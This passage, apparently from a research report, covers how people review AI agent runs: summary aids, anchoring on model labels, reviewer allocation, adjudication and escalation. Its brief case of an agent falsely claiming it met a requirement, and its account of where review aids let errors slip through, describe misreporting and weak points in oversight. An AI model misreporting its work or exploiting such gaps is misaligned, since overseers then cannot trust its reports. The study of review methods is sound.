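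Participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. Many who accepted a wrong answer wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still execute a step badly, and a flowchart mostly shows the plan. In the customer-file run, the plan was "find duplicates, remove them, save, check", which is what a careful person would do.

For the third study, the researchers recruited new participants and added the checklist to the full log. Green ticks, yellow question marks and red crosses showed whether the agent had met each requirement, and clicking one showed the relevant evidence. Each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard display, and half of the answers were wrong. The first two rows below give counts derived from the published averages.

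| | Standard display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after catching an error (1 to 7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence after missing an error | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

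Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report these differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When participants caught an error, they took less time with the new interface (g = −0.65, interval −1.54 to 0.12), but the effect across all answers was smaller (g = −0.29). Accuracy rose from 73 to 77 percent (g = 0.18).

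All of that gain in accuracy comes from two right answers that participants rejected when using the standard display. They caught the same number of wrong answers, 13 of 24, with either display. Faster detection would still be useful if it held up in a larger study.

The change in confidence is more worrying. Participants who missed an error were more confident with the new interface than with the standard display (g = 0.85, interval 0.01 to 1.88). With the standard display, they were much less confident after accepting a wrong answer than after accepting a right one, so a team could have used low confidence to choose runs for a second look. That difference disappeared with the new interface. Participants missed only 11 errors with each display, but a team that adds ticks to its review screen should check whether its reviewers are still less confident when they accept wrong answers.

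The researchers made the aids by hand from the agent's account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the checklist had a tick beside that requirement. The study is therefore a good test of a summariser that accepts the agent's claims without checking them. A summariser that compared the claims with the web pages might produce better checklists, but it would make mistakes of its own.

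### Trace2Flow and the workflow graph

*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. The paper's tool, Trace2Flow, turns the record of a finished run into a graph. Each node is an operation, such as reading a file or sorting a list, and the lines between nodes show how data passed from one operation to the next. A reviewer can open a node to see its inputs and outputs, or rerun that step.

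Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed finished runs in 46 sessions, half of them with the graph. In the other half, they saw the prompt, a list of completed steps and the final output. With the graph, they recalled 94 percent of the agent's main steps, compared with 78 percent without it. They also answered more questions about the process correctly (82 percent versus 57 percent) and detected more errors.

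| Task | Error in the run | Detected without graph | Detected with graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening job applicants | The agent accepted a fictional place as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Sorting news articles | The prompt swapped the destinations of relevant and irrelevant articles | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Cataloguing books | The prompt left out a separate sheet for non-fiction | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
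| Adding customer reviews | The agent read the existing reviews but did not use them to filter out repeats | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| All tasks | | 7 of 23 (30%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |

The overall difference was statistically significant in a model that accounted for differences between tasks and people. The results for individual tasks are only suggestive because each task had five or six sessions per condition.

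Every run in Wu and colleagues' study contained an error, so a participant who rejected every run would have scored perfectly. The tool's graphs may have made people better at recognising faults, more suspicious in general, or both. Wu and colleagues would have needed some correct runs to tell these apart. They also refined the tool on the same tasks they used in the study, so its graphs may be less accurate for other tasks.

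### Why the two sets of results differ

The comparison groups explain part of the difference. In the third Magentic-UI study, everyone had the full log and screenshots, so the new interface mainly added a layer of interpretation. In the Trace2Flow study, only people with the graph could see the inputs and outputs of individual steps. The graph may have helped largely by giving them that evidence, and a plain but complete log might have given some of the same benefit.

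The type of error matters too. Errors such as sending data to the wrong place or omitting a branch show in the shape of the graph. The news and book tasks contained errors of this kind, and participants detected 10 of 11 with the graph and 5 of 12 without it. For the other two tasks, they detected 5 of 12 errors with the graph and 2 of 11 without it. The graph helped least with the fictional place name, because it can show that the agent checked an applicant's location but not that the location doesn't exist.

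The customer-file run contains both kinds of error. A graph would show the cleaned list going back into the original file, a mistake a reviewer could spot at a glance. The deletion of customers without an email address would look like an ordinary deduplication step unless the reviewer opened the step and looked at the rows.

Participants in the Trace2Flow study also did better when they compared sources, for example by checking the prompt against the output. They judged the run correctly in 17 of the 23 sessions where they did this, but in 1 of the 10 where they looked only at the output and neither of the 2 where they looked only at the graph. However, participants chose how to review, and someone who already suspects a fault has more reason to compare sources. A study that assigned people to do so would show how much it helps.

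### Aids that point to errors

*DiLLS* (2026) tested a developer tool that combines an index, summaries and markers for failed plans and actions. Twelve people each diagnosed two failed runs, one with the tool and one with the raw log, and had 20 minutes per run. They reported an average of 3.67 failures with the tool and 2.25 without it. Three people reviewed each run with the tool and three with the raw log. With the tool, all three agreed on 58 percent of the failures that anyone reported, compared with 20 percent with the raw log.

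This is some of the best evidence that a summary can make reviewers more consistent about where a long run went wrong. But the three people using the tool saw the same markers, which may partly explain why they agreed. The on-screen flags in *Counsel* raise the same concern. Every run in the *DiLLS* study also produced a wrong answer, so the study provides little information about false alarms.

Reviewers may also treat a list of suspected errors as complete. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which developers looked for issues that researchers had planted in code. Some started from a ChatGPT review, which on average had missed more than half of the issues. They found barely any of the issues ChatGPT had missed, and their reviews found no more planted issues in total than fully manual reviews did.

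Checking a flag takes less work than searching for an error, and a reviewer who has confirmed several flags may feel that the job is done. A team could ask reviewers to search part of an agent trajectory before showing them any flags, then count how many of the errors they found had not been flagged.

### Judging after seeing a model's label

*DiLLS* used a summary to help people find errors. Some projects go further and give people a finished grade to accept or correct, as in the 2024 round of TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search technology. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) describes how people judged whether a cited passage gave full, partial or no support to a sentence in an AI-written answer. GPT-4o judged the same pairs of sentences and passages.

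| | Judged from scratch | Judged after seeing GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | 22 | 14 |
| Judgments | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Same label as GPT-4o | 56% | 72% |
| Person chose "no support", GPT-4o "partial" | 15.1% | 8.5% |
| Person chose "no support", GPT-4o "full" | 5.9% | 6.3% |

Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for how often the judges used each label, rises from about 0.33 to 0.57 when calculated from the published counts, so label frequency does not explain the increase in agreement. But the two conditions covered different topics, and the second set may have been easier to judge.

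The last two rows suggest that seeing GPT-4o's label mostly affected borderline cases, where people differed from it much less often. They still overruled it about as often when the disagreement was extreme. Anchoring could explain this, because a person who is unsure whether a passage gives partial support or none can easily settle for the answer already on the screen. We would also expect this pattern if the label made people reread the passage and notice something they had missed.

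Thakur and colleagues have some evidence for the second explanation. Another person rejudged 537 of the disagreements from scratch. For topics in the first condition, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51 percent of the time and with the original human judge 31 percent of the time. Some original judges had apparently not read passages carefully and missed support in the middle or at the end.

This does not show that seeing the label made the grades more accurate. If people accept a wrong label, the result counts as an agreement, and the second person reviewed only disagreements. A rough calculation also shows how far agreement can outrun accuracy. Suppose that people start with 56 percent agreement and give in to the model on a random 36 percent of the cases where they would have disagreed. Agreement then becomes

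0.56 + 0.36 × 0.44 = 0.72

which matches the observed figure. If the second person's judgments are the truth, GPT-4o is right in 51 percent of the disputed cases and the original judge in 31 percent, so the change in accuracy is

0.36 × 0.44 × (0.51 − 0.31) = 0.03

Agreement rises by 16 percentage points, but accuracy rises by only 3. If the model were right less often than people in the disputed cases, agreement would rise by the same amount and accuracy would fall. Accuracy would rise more if people deferred to the model mainly when it was right, but we can't tell from agreement alone whether they did.

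*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a cleaner experiment, which confirms that suggested labels can change people's answers. In it, 410 people assigned themes to excerpts from conversations about health and local issues. Different people labelled the same excerpts with and without suggestions from a language model. The suggestions shifted the labels towards the model's and, in most conditions, made people more confident, but didn't make them faster. When the researchers used the assisted labels to evaluate the model, its measured performance rose significantly.

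The task had several plausible answers, so the assisted labels weren't necessarily worse. But using them to test the model would favor it, because its output had influenced them. A team that tests an automated trajectory grader against human grades should therefore collect at least some of those grades from people who haven't seen the grader's output.

### Evidence without a verdict

An aid can give reviewers evidence without giving a grade. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) compared ten forms of AI assistance for people checking whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. It focused mainly on 280 sentences about which the AI checker had low confidence. On these, the checker was right 60.5 percent of the time, while the majority verdict of unassisted people was right 71.3 percent of the time.

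When people saw only search results and quotations, the AI's assistance helped where the AI was right and did no harm where it was wrong. Adding the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence made people rely on the AI too much. For someone reviewing an agent's trajectory, the equivalent of showing only the evidence would be a screen that puts the requirement "keep the original file unchanged" next to the command that wrote to that file, with no tick or cross. The reviewer would have to look at the command to give a grade.

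The benefit may not last. Jain and colleagues found that as people improved with practice, showing them the evidence alone stopped helping, and the more leading forms of assistance became harmful. A review screen designed for new staff may therefore need retesting after a few months.

A second study also found that the value of help depends on whether the model is right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, with or without the model's two leading answers. Seeing those answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but by only 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, when it was wrong. Both studies used short items rather than long records, so the size of the effect may differ for trajectories.

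### Surgical evidence

Surgical researchers have built systems that could supply similar aids for operation videos. One of them, SAIS, rates short clips of suturing as high or low skill and highlights the frames that most affected its rating. A reviewer could use the highlights as an index, but they only partly matched the frames that trained human raters considered important, and the match was worse at some hospitals than at others. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random highlighting would score roughly 0.30, the highlights for needle handling scored 0.49 at one hospital and 0.63 at another. The match also differed between groups of surgeons at the same hospital.

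The accuracy of SAIS's ratings also varied with the surgeon's experience and the hospital. *Human visual explanations mitigate bias in AI-based assessment of surgeon skills* (Kiyasseh, Laca et al., 2023) measured how often its low ratings for driving a needle through tissue were right. At one hospital in California, they were right about 85 percent of the time for less experienced surgeons and 75 percent for more experienced ones. At a hospital in Houston, they were right 57 percent of the time for less experienced surgeons and 80 percent for more experienced ones. A reviewer who learned in California to be wary of low ratings for experienced surgeons would be wary of the wrong group in Houston.

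Kiyasseh and colleagues reduced this bias by training SAIS on human explanations, but the improvement varied between hospitals and skills. Reviewers using the same system would receive the same remaining errors about the same surgeons, so averaging their grades would not remove those errors.

No published trial appears to compare surgeons' grades of the same videos with and without automated phase labels. *Artificial intelligence-assisted phase recognition and skill assessment in laparoscopic surgery*, a systematic review, describes automated assessment as faster and less subjective than manual grading. Those claims are about software that does the grading itself, so they don't show whether on-screen labels would make human reviewers more accurate.

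The closest comparison is in *Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy*. Surgeons watched a 10- to 15-second clip and drew the line where they would cut. They then watched the same clip with AI highlighting anatomical structures and drew the line again. Three experts who hadn't helped develop the AI scored both lines. The study concludes that the AI improved surgeons' decisions, but the highlighted version always came second, so seeing the clip twice could account for some of the improvement. Choosing where to cut is also a different task from grading someone else's operation.

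### The missing experiment

The studies so far do not separate three effects: the benefit of a correct summary, the harm of a faulty one, and the effect of seeing a summary before forming one's own view. An experiment could do so by randomly assigning reviewers of the same trajectory to correct, incomplete or wrong summaries, and by showing each summary to some reviewers before their first grade and to others after it.

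For the customer-file run, the correct summary would mention that the agent treated blank emails as matching. The incomplete one would be accurate but leave this out. The wrong one would state that all 389 deleted rows were duplicates. Reviewers who saw the summary afterwards would read the trajectory and submit a grade they could not change, then read the summary and submit a second grade. Another group would never see a summary but could also revise their grade, because a second look may help by itself.

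Suppose these were the shares of reviewers who had found the error by their final grade.

| Summary | Shown before the first grade | Shown after the first grade |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 75% |
| Incomplete | 35% | 50% |
| Wrong | 25% | 45% |
| None | 50% | 50% |

In this invented result, a correct summary helps reviewers whenever they see it, while an incomplete one does harm only if they see it first. The best policy therefore depends on the share of summaries that are correct, q. If the rest are incomplete, reviewers find the error with probability 0.80q + 0.35(1 − q) when they see the summary first, and 0.75q + 0.50(1 − q) when they see it afterwards. Showing the summary first is better than showing none if q is above one-third, but it is better than showing the summary afterwards only if q is above three-quarters.

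The experiment would also need runs without mistakes, some with summaries that falsely report a mistake. Researchers should record agreement, time and confidence alongside accuracy. If reviewers given a wrong summary agreed with each other more often and were more confident than reviewers given no summary, but found fewer errors, that would be direct evidence that a shared summary can make bad grades look reliable.

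This experiment would take almost 600 hours of reading, before adding any sound runs. As in the fatigue experiment, detecting a 15-point fall in the detection rate takes about 170 readings per group, and there would be seven groups, with each reading taking half an hour. Researchers could start with three groups: no summary, an incomplete summary shown first, and the same summary shown afterwards. That would take about 255 hours and would test omission, the fault that reviewers are least likely to notice for themselves.

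## How to divide a fixed amount of review time

A team with 30 hours of reviewers' time can complete about 60 gradings at half an hour each, which is roughly how long it took to grade a data-analysis run in *Counsel*. It could assign one reviewer to each of 60 trajectories, or have six reviewers all grade the same ten. The better choice depends on whether the team wants to know how good an agent is or what happened in one particular run.

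### Splitting a grade into its sources

Generalizability theory is a method for making such choices. Like the intraclass correlation, it treats a grade as a sum, but with more terms. If reviewer r grades agent a on task t, the grade is

x_atr = μ + a + t + r + (at) + (ar) + (tr) + e

Here μ is the overall average, a is how good the agent is, t is how easy the task is, and r is how lenient the reviewer is. The terms in brackets are interactions. The agent-by-task term (at) is large if some agents are better with spreadsheets and others with websites. It also includes luck in individual runs if the agent attempts each task only once. The agent-by-reviewer term (ar) covers a reviewer's preference for one agent's style, and the task-by-reviewer term (tr) covers a reviewer's strictness about one kind of task. Everything else, such as lapses of attention, goes into e.

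Each term has a variance, which researchers estimate in a "G study" by having several reviewers grade the same agents on the same tasks. If the agents' ranking changes from task to task no matter who grades them, the agent-by-task variance is large. The National Council on Measurement in Education's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory Slides* (2025) gives the example of a writing test in which two raters grade 100 people on four prompts.

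Researchers then use the variances in a "D study" (D for decision) to predict the reliability of designs that nobody has tried. If the same n_r reviewers grade every agent on the same n_t tasks, the reliability of the agents' average grades is

σ_a² / (σ_a² + σ_at²/n_t + σ_ar²/n_r + σ_e²/(n_t n_r))

Task difficulty and reviewers' severity count as error if agents face different tasks or reviewers, or if their scores are compared with a pass mark. Otherwise neither counts, just as severity doesn't count in the consistency ICC.

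### An example from anaesthesia

In *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians*, Sinz, Banerjee and colleagues (2021) filmed 18 anaesthetists as each handled two simulated emergencies. All 18 treated local anaesthetic poisoning. For the second emergency, ten treated malignant hyperthermia, a dangerous reaction to anaesthetics, and eight treated hidden bleeding. Two trained raters scored every video from 1 to 9. These are the estimated variances for the behavioural score, which covers vigilance, decisions, communication and teamwork.

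| Source | Poisoning and hyperthermia (10 people) | Poisoning and bleeding (8 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1.10 (23.8%) | 0.69 (8.8%) |
| Scenario | 0 | 3.51 (44.8%) |
| Rater | 0 | 0.51 (6.5%) |
| Person by scenario | 2.14 (46.2%) | 1.21 (15.5%) |
| Person by rater | 0.42 (9.1%) | 0.93 (11.9%) |
| Scenario by rater | 0.16 (3.4%) | 0 |
| Remainder | 0.81 (17.6%) | 0.99 (12.6%) |
| Predicted reliability, 2 scenarios and 2 raters | 0.43 | 0.34 |
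| Predicted reliability, 20 scenarios and 2 raters | 0.76 | 0.56 |

People in the hyperthermia group who handled one emergency well often handled the other badly. This is the largest source of variance in that group, and adding raters can't reduce it. With 20 gradings per person, the formula predicts a reliability of 0.70 if two raters each grade ten scenarios, but only 0.49 if ten raters each grade two scenarios.

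Sinz and colleagues conclude that a reliability of 0.70 would take more than 20 scenarios with two raters, and that adding raters would help little. But the estimates differ widely between their two groups. Ten scenarios would be enough given the hyperthermia group's variances, while two raters could never get above 0.60 given the bleeding group's, because adding scenarios doesn't reduce a rater's consistent preference for certain people. All these estimates are rough because each group had only eight or ten people. The raters were unusually well prepared. Nine started a training programme that began with two days in person, and seven qualified, so the rater variances would probably be larger in an ordinary project.

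Surgical studies suggest that the number of cases needed depends heavily on how much the cases vary. *Assessing the surgical skills of trainees in the operating theatre* (Beard, Marriott and colleagues, 2011) collected 1,635 assessments of 85 trainees in 437 operations. On a procedure-specific scale, three assessors who each watched a different case of the same procedure gave a reliability above 0.80. For a mix of procedures, the same scale needed many cases and many assessors. In *Are Video Recordings Reliable for Assessing Surgical Performance* (Frithioff, Frendø and colleagues, 2023), which covered a single procedure, drilling out the bone behind the ear, two raters grading two videos of each trainee were enough to exceed 0.80. In contrast, the eight-station surgical examination in *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence* had a reliability of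 0.70 and would have needed 14 stations to exceed 0.80.

A few trajectories may be enough to rank similar agents at fixing one kind of bug, but ranking them overall would require many different tasks.

### Sixty gradings to compare agents

Suppose the variance is 0.10 between agents, 0.40 for agent-by-task and 0.50 for the remaining reviewer error, leaving reviewers' overall severity aside. These figures are invented, but they describe a common situation in which the agents are close in quality and each is better at some tasks than others. The 60 gradings then give these reliabilities:

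60 tasks, one reviewer each: 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.40/60 + 0.50/60) = 0.87

20 tasks, three reviewers each: 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.40/20 + 0.50/60) = 0.78

10 tasks, six reviewers each: 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.40/10 + 0.50/60) = 0.67

The reviewer error is 0.50/60 in every line because the agent's average always contains 60 gradings. Only the agent-by-task error changes, and it is smallest with the most tasks. One reviewer per task is therefore best whatever the two variances are, as long as grading is the only expense.

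New tasks may cost money too, since somebody has to write them and run the agent. If a new task costs as much as c gradings, the best number of reviewers per task is roughly

√(c × σ_e² / σ_at²)

With the variances above, two reviewers per task are better than one if a new task takes more than 48 minutes of a reviewer's time, the equivalent of 1.6 gradings. If it takes as long as ten gradings, three or four reviewers per task are best.

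A team that has run out of tasks can also run the agent again on the old ones, since agents often behave differently the second time. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026), a safety test for agents that use tools, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate rose from 3 percent with one run per test case to 8 percent with five. Grading a new run reduces the error due to chance variation between runs, which a second opinion on the old run can't do.

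### One trajectory

In an incident review, the team wants to know whether this run exposed customers' data, and 59 other runs can't answer that. The agent-by-task variance is no longer error, because how this agent did on this task is exactly what the reviewers are trying to judge. With the same invented variances, and task difficulty still left aside, the reliability of a single trajectory's grade is

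(0.10 + 0.40) / (0.10 + 0.40 + 0.50/n_r)

| Design | Reliability of the agent's average | Reliability of one trajectory's grade |
|---|---|---|
| 60 tasks, 1 reviewer each | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 20 tasks, 3 reviewers each | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 10 tasks, 6 reviewers each | 0.67 | 0.86 |

The best design for comparing agents is the worst for judging a single run, because the only way to average out error in one run's grade is to add reviewers, and many may be needed. In *Development of a reliable surgical quality assurance tool for gastrectomy*, three assessors graded 62 sets of photographs from stomach removals with a reliability of 0.557, and the D study predicted that reaching 0.80 would take 13 assessors. The number also depends on what is being graded. *The Utility of Peers and Trained Raters* (2022) reports that two raters were enough for one surgical task, while another needed more than 11 faculty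 surgeons.

Averaging suits quality scores, but an incident review usually has to find an error, and one reviewer who spots it may be enough. If each reviewer has an independent 40 percent chance of finding the error, the chance that at least one finds it is 78 percent with three reviewers and 95 percent with six. A majority vote would lose most of that benefit, because the reviewers who missed the error would outvote the one who found it. It makes more sense for reviewers to read the run separately and then examine every suspected error together.

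### Grading a subset twice

If each trajectory has only one reviewer, a team can't tell how reliable the grades are. To find out, it can have a second person grade a random subset without seeing the first grades. If each of 200 trajectories takes half an hour to grade, regrading 40 adds 20 hours to the original 100.

Forty pairs give only a rough estimate of single-reviewer reliability. If the estimate is 0.50, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.23 to 0.70. With 100 pairs, it runs from about 0.34 to 0.63. That precision is enough to detect nearly useless grades, but not to choose confidently between two and three reviewers.

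Skipping this step can make a large study hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude annotate failed agent runs. They compared its results with existing human labels but had no figure for how well people using their protocol agree with each other. They call a human check of a subset the obvious next step and expect it might change some of the error-type labels.

Human grades for a subset can also correct a model's grades for the rest. Suppose a model passes 70 percent of 1,000 runs, and a person grades a random 100 of them. If the model passed eight that the person failed, and failed two that the person passed, the corrected pass rate is 70 − 6 = 64 percent. The standard error is about 3 percentage points, compared with about 5 for the person's 100 grades alone. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a way to calculate how many human labels this method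 needs. It also warns that expert ratings remain the standard for safety assessments. The correction is only as good as the person's grades, so any error that the person and the model both miss would remain.

### Adjudicating disagreements or averaging them

When two reviewers disagree, a team can ask a third to decide. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with people, uses this procedure to check its automated judges. Its plan includes 120 agent actions, each labelled independently by two people.

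For pass-or-fail verdicts, having a third reviewer grade only the runs on which the first two disagree gives the same result as a majority vote of three equally good reviewers, with fewer gradings. Once two reviewers agree, a third vote can't change the majority. If each is right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the first two disagree on 32 of 100 runs. Adjudication then takes 232 gradings instead of 300, and either method is right 89.6 percent of the time. An expert adjudicator who is right 95 percent of the time would raise that to 94.4 percent. But adjudication can't correct runs on which the first two reviewers make the same mistake, because the adjudicator never sees them.

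For quality scores, averaging is better than replacing the reviewers' scores with an adjudicator's. If one reviewer's reliability is 0.50, the average of two has a reliability of 0.67 by the Spearman–Brown formula. Using only the score of an equally reliable adjudicator would lower it to 0.50, while averaging all three would raise it to 0.75. Averaging doesn't work for error locations, because the average of step 40 and step 300 is step 170, where there may be no error.

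These are calculations, not experimental results, and no study appears to have compared adjudication with averaging on agent trajectories. An adjudicator who sees the earlier verdicts may defer to the more confident reviewer, so it is safer to get the adjudicator's own verdict before showing the earlier ones.

### Rotating reviewers

If one reviewer grades all of agent A's runs and a harsher one grades all of agent B's, agent B will look worse however many runs they grade. Olsen and colleagues note that if there had been a pass mark, the wrong people could have passed or failed because of the gap between their two surgeons' grades.

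A team can prevent this by giving every reviewer an equal share of every agent's runs. With three agents, three sets of tasks and three reviewers, the schedule could look like this:

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task set 1 | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 |
| Task set 2 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Reviewer 1 |
| Task set 3 | Reviewer 3 | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 |

Each reviewer's severity now affects all three agents equally. This takes no extra gradings, but every reviewer has to learn every set of tasks, which could take a lot of time if the tasks need specialist knowledge.

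Surgical researchers already use such schedules. *A New Procedure-Based Assessment of Operative Skills in Gastric Bypass Surgery* assigned video fragments to 12 surgeons using a Graeco-Latin square, a more elaborate version. Each surgeon saw three parts of the operation, performed by people at three levels of experience. Sinz and colleagues assigned videos at random and made sure no rater saw the same anaesthetist twice in a row.

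Rotation also reduces the effect of a reviewer's preference for one agent. With the anaesthesia variances for the hyperthermia group, the formula predicts a reliability of 0.61 for ten scenarios all graded by the same rater, although Sinz and colleagues describe this as the prediction for "1 randomly selected rater for each". If a different rater grades each scenario, the person-by-rater variance is also divided by ten, and the prediction rises to 0.77 for the same number of gradings.

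Reviewers should also work under the same conditions throughout, or rotate through the different conditions. Frithioff and colleagues found that some raters' scores changed when they switched between inspecting the surgical result in person and watching a video.

### Sending only doubtful cases to experts

Expert time goes further if somebody can tell which cases need it. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this on 16 AI systems that each answered 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system stated its confidence in every answer. Answers below a chosen confidence went to a person, and the rest stood without review. If c is the share accepted without review, a is the accuracy of those answers, and h is the success rate of human review, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

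R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

The researchers chose each system's threshold on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. A system qualified if the lower 95 percent confidence bound on R was at least 76 percent. The table shows five of the systems.

| System | Accuracy without review | Share sent to people | Estimated R | Lowest h at which it still qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 66.1% |
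| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 80.5% |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 65.9% | 67.7% | 86.0% | 78.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human review. Its confidence was a poorer guide to which answers were wrong. Given one right and one wrong answer chosen at random, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one about 68 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4 about 60 percent. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different confidence values, and it met the target only when humans reviewed everything. The researchers aimed for 81 percent on the first half to allow for chance, so the shares of human review are not exact minimums.

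The main weakness is that Chatrath and colleagues assumed h, the success rate of human review, was 90 percent and did not measure it. They acknowledge how much depends on this assumption. Averaged over all 16 systems and a range of targets, lowering h to 80 percent raised the share of cases sent to people from 53 to 76 percent. At 80 percent, GPT-5.4's threshold in the table would no longer qualify. Doubtful cases are also likely to be hard for people, so h may be lower for those cases than for ordinary ones. A team should measure its own experts' accuracy on doubtful cases before relying on a figure like 90 percent.

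Signs of doubt other than the agent's confidence can also help decide which runs a person should review. Asif and colleagues send a run to a person when automated judges disagree or report low confidence, when checks of the final state are inconclusive, or when something odd happened during execution. The reviewer gets a short packet with the disputed steps, the relevant rule, and the state of the system before and after. Reviewing the packet should take much less time than reading the whole run. However, it also contains the judges' labels, which could anchor the reviewer, and it may leave out an error that no judge noticed.

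Escalation can't catch errors that raise no doubt. According to the published figures, about 16 percent of the Sonnet 5 answers accepted without review were wrong, and these errors made up 11 percent of all its answers. Experts should check a random sample of the answers accepted without review, as they should with runs that two reviewers agree to pass. A sample of 50 from Sonnet 5 would contain about eight wrong answers.
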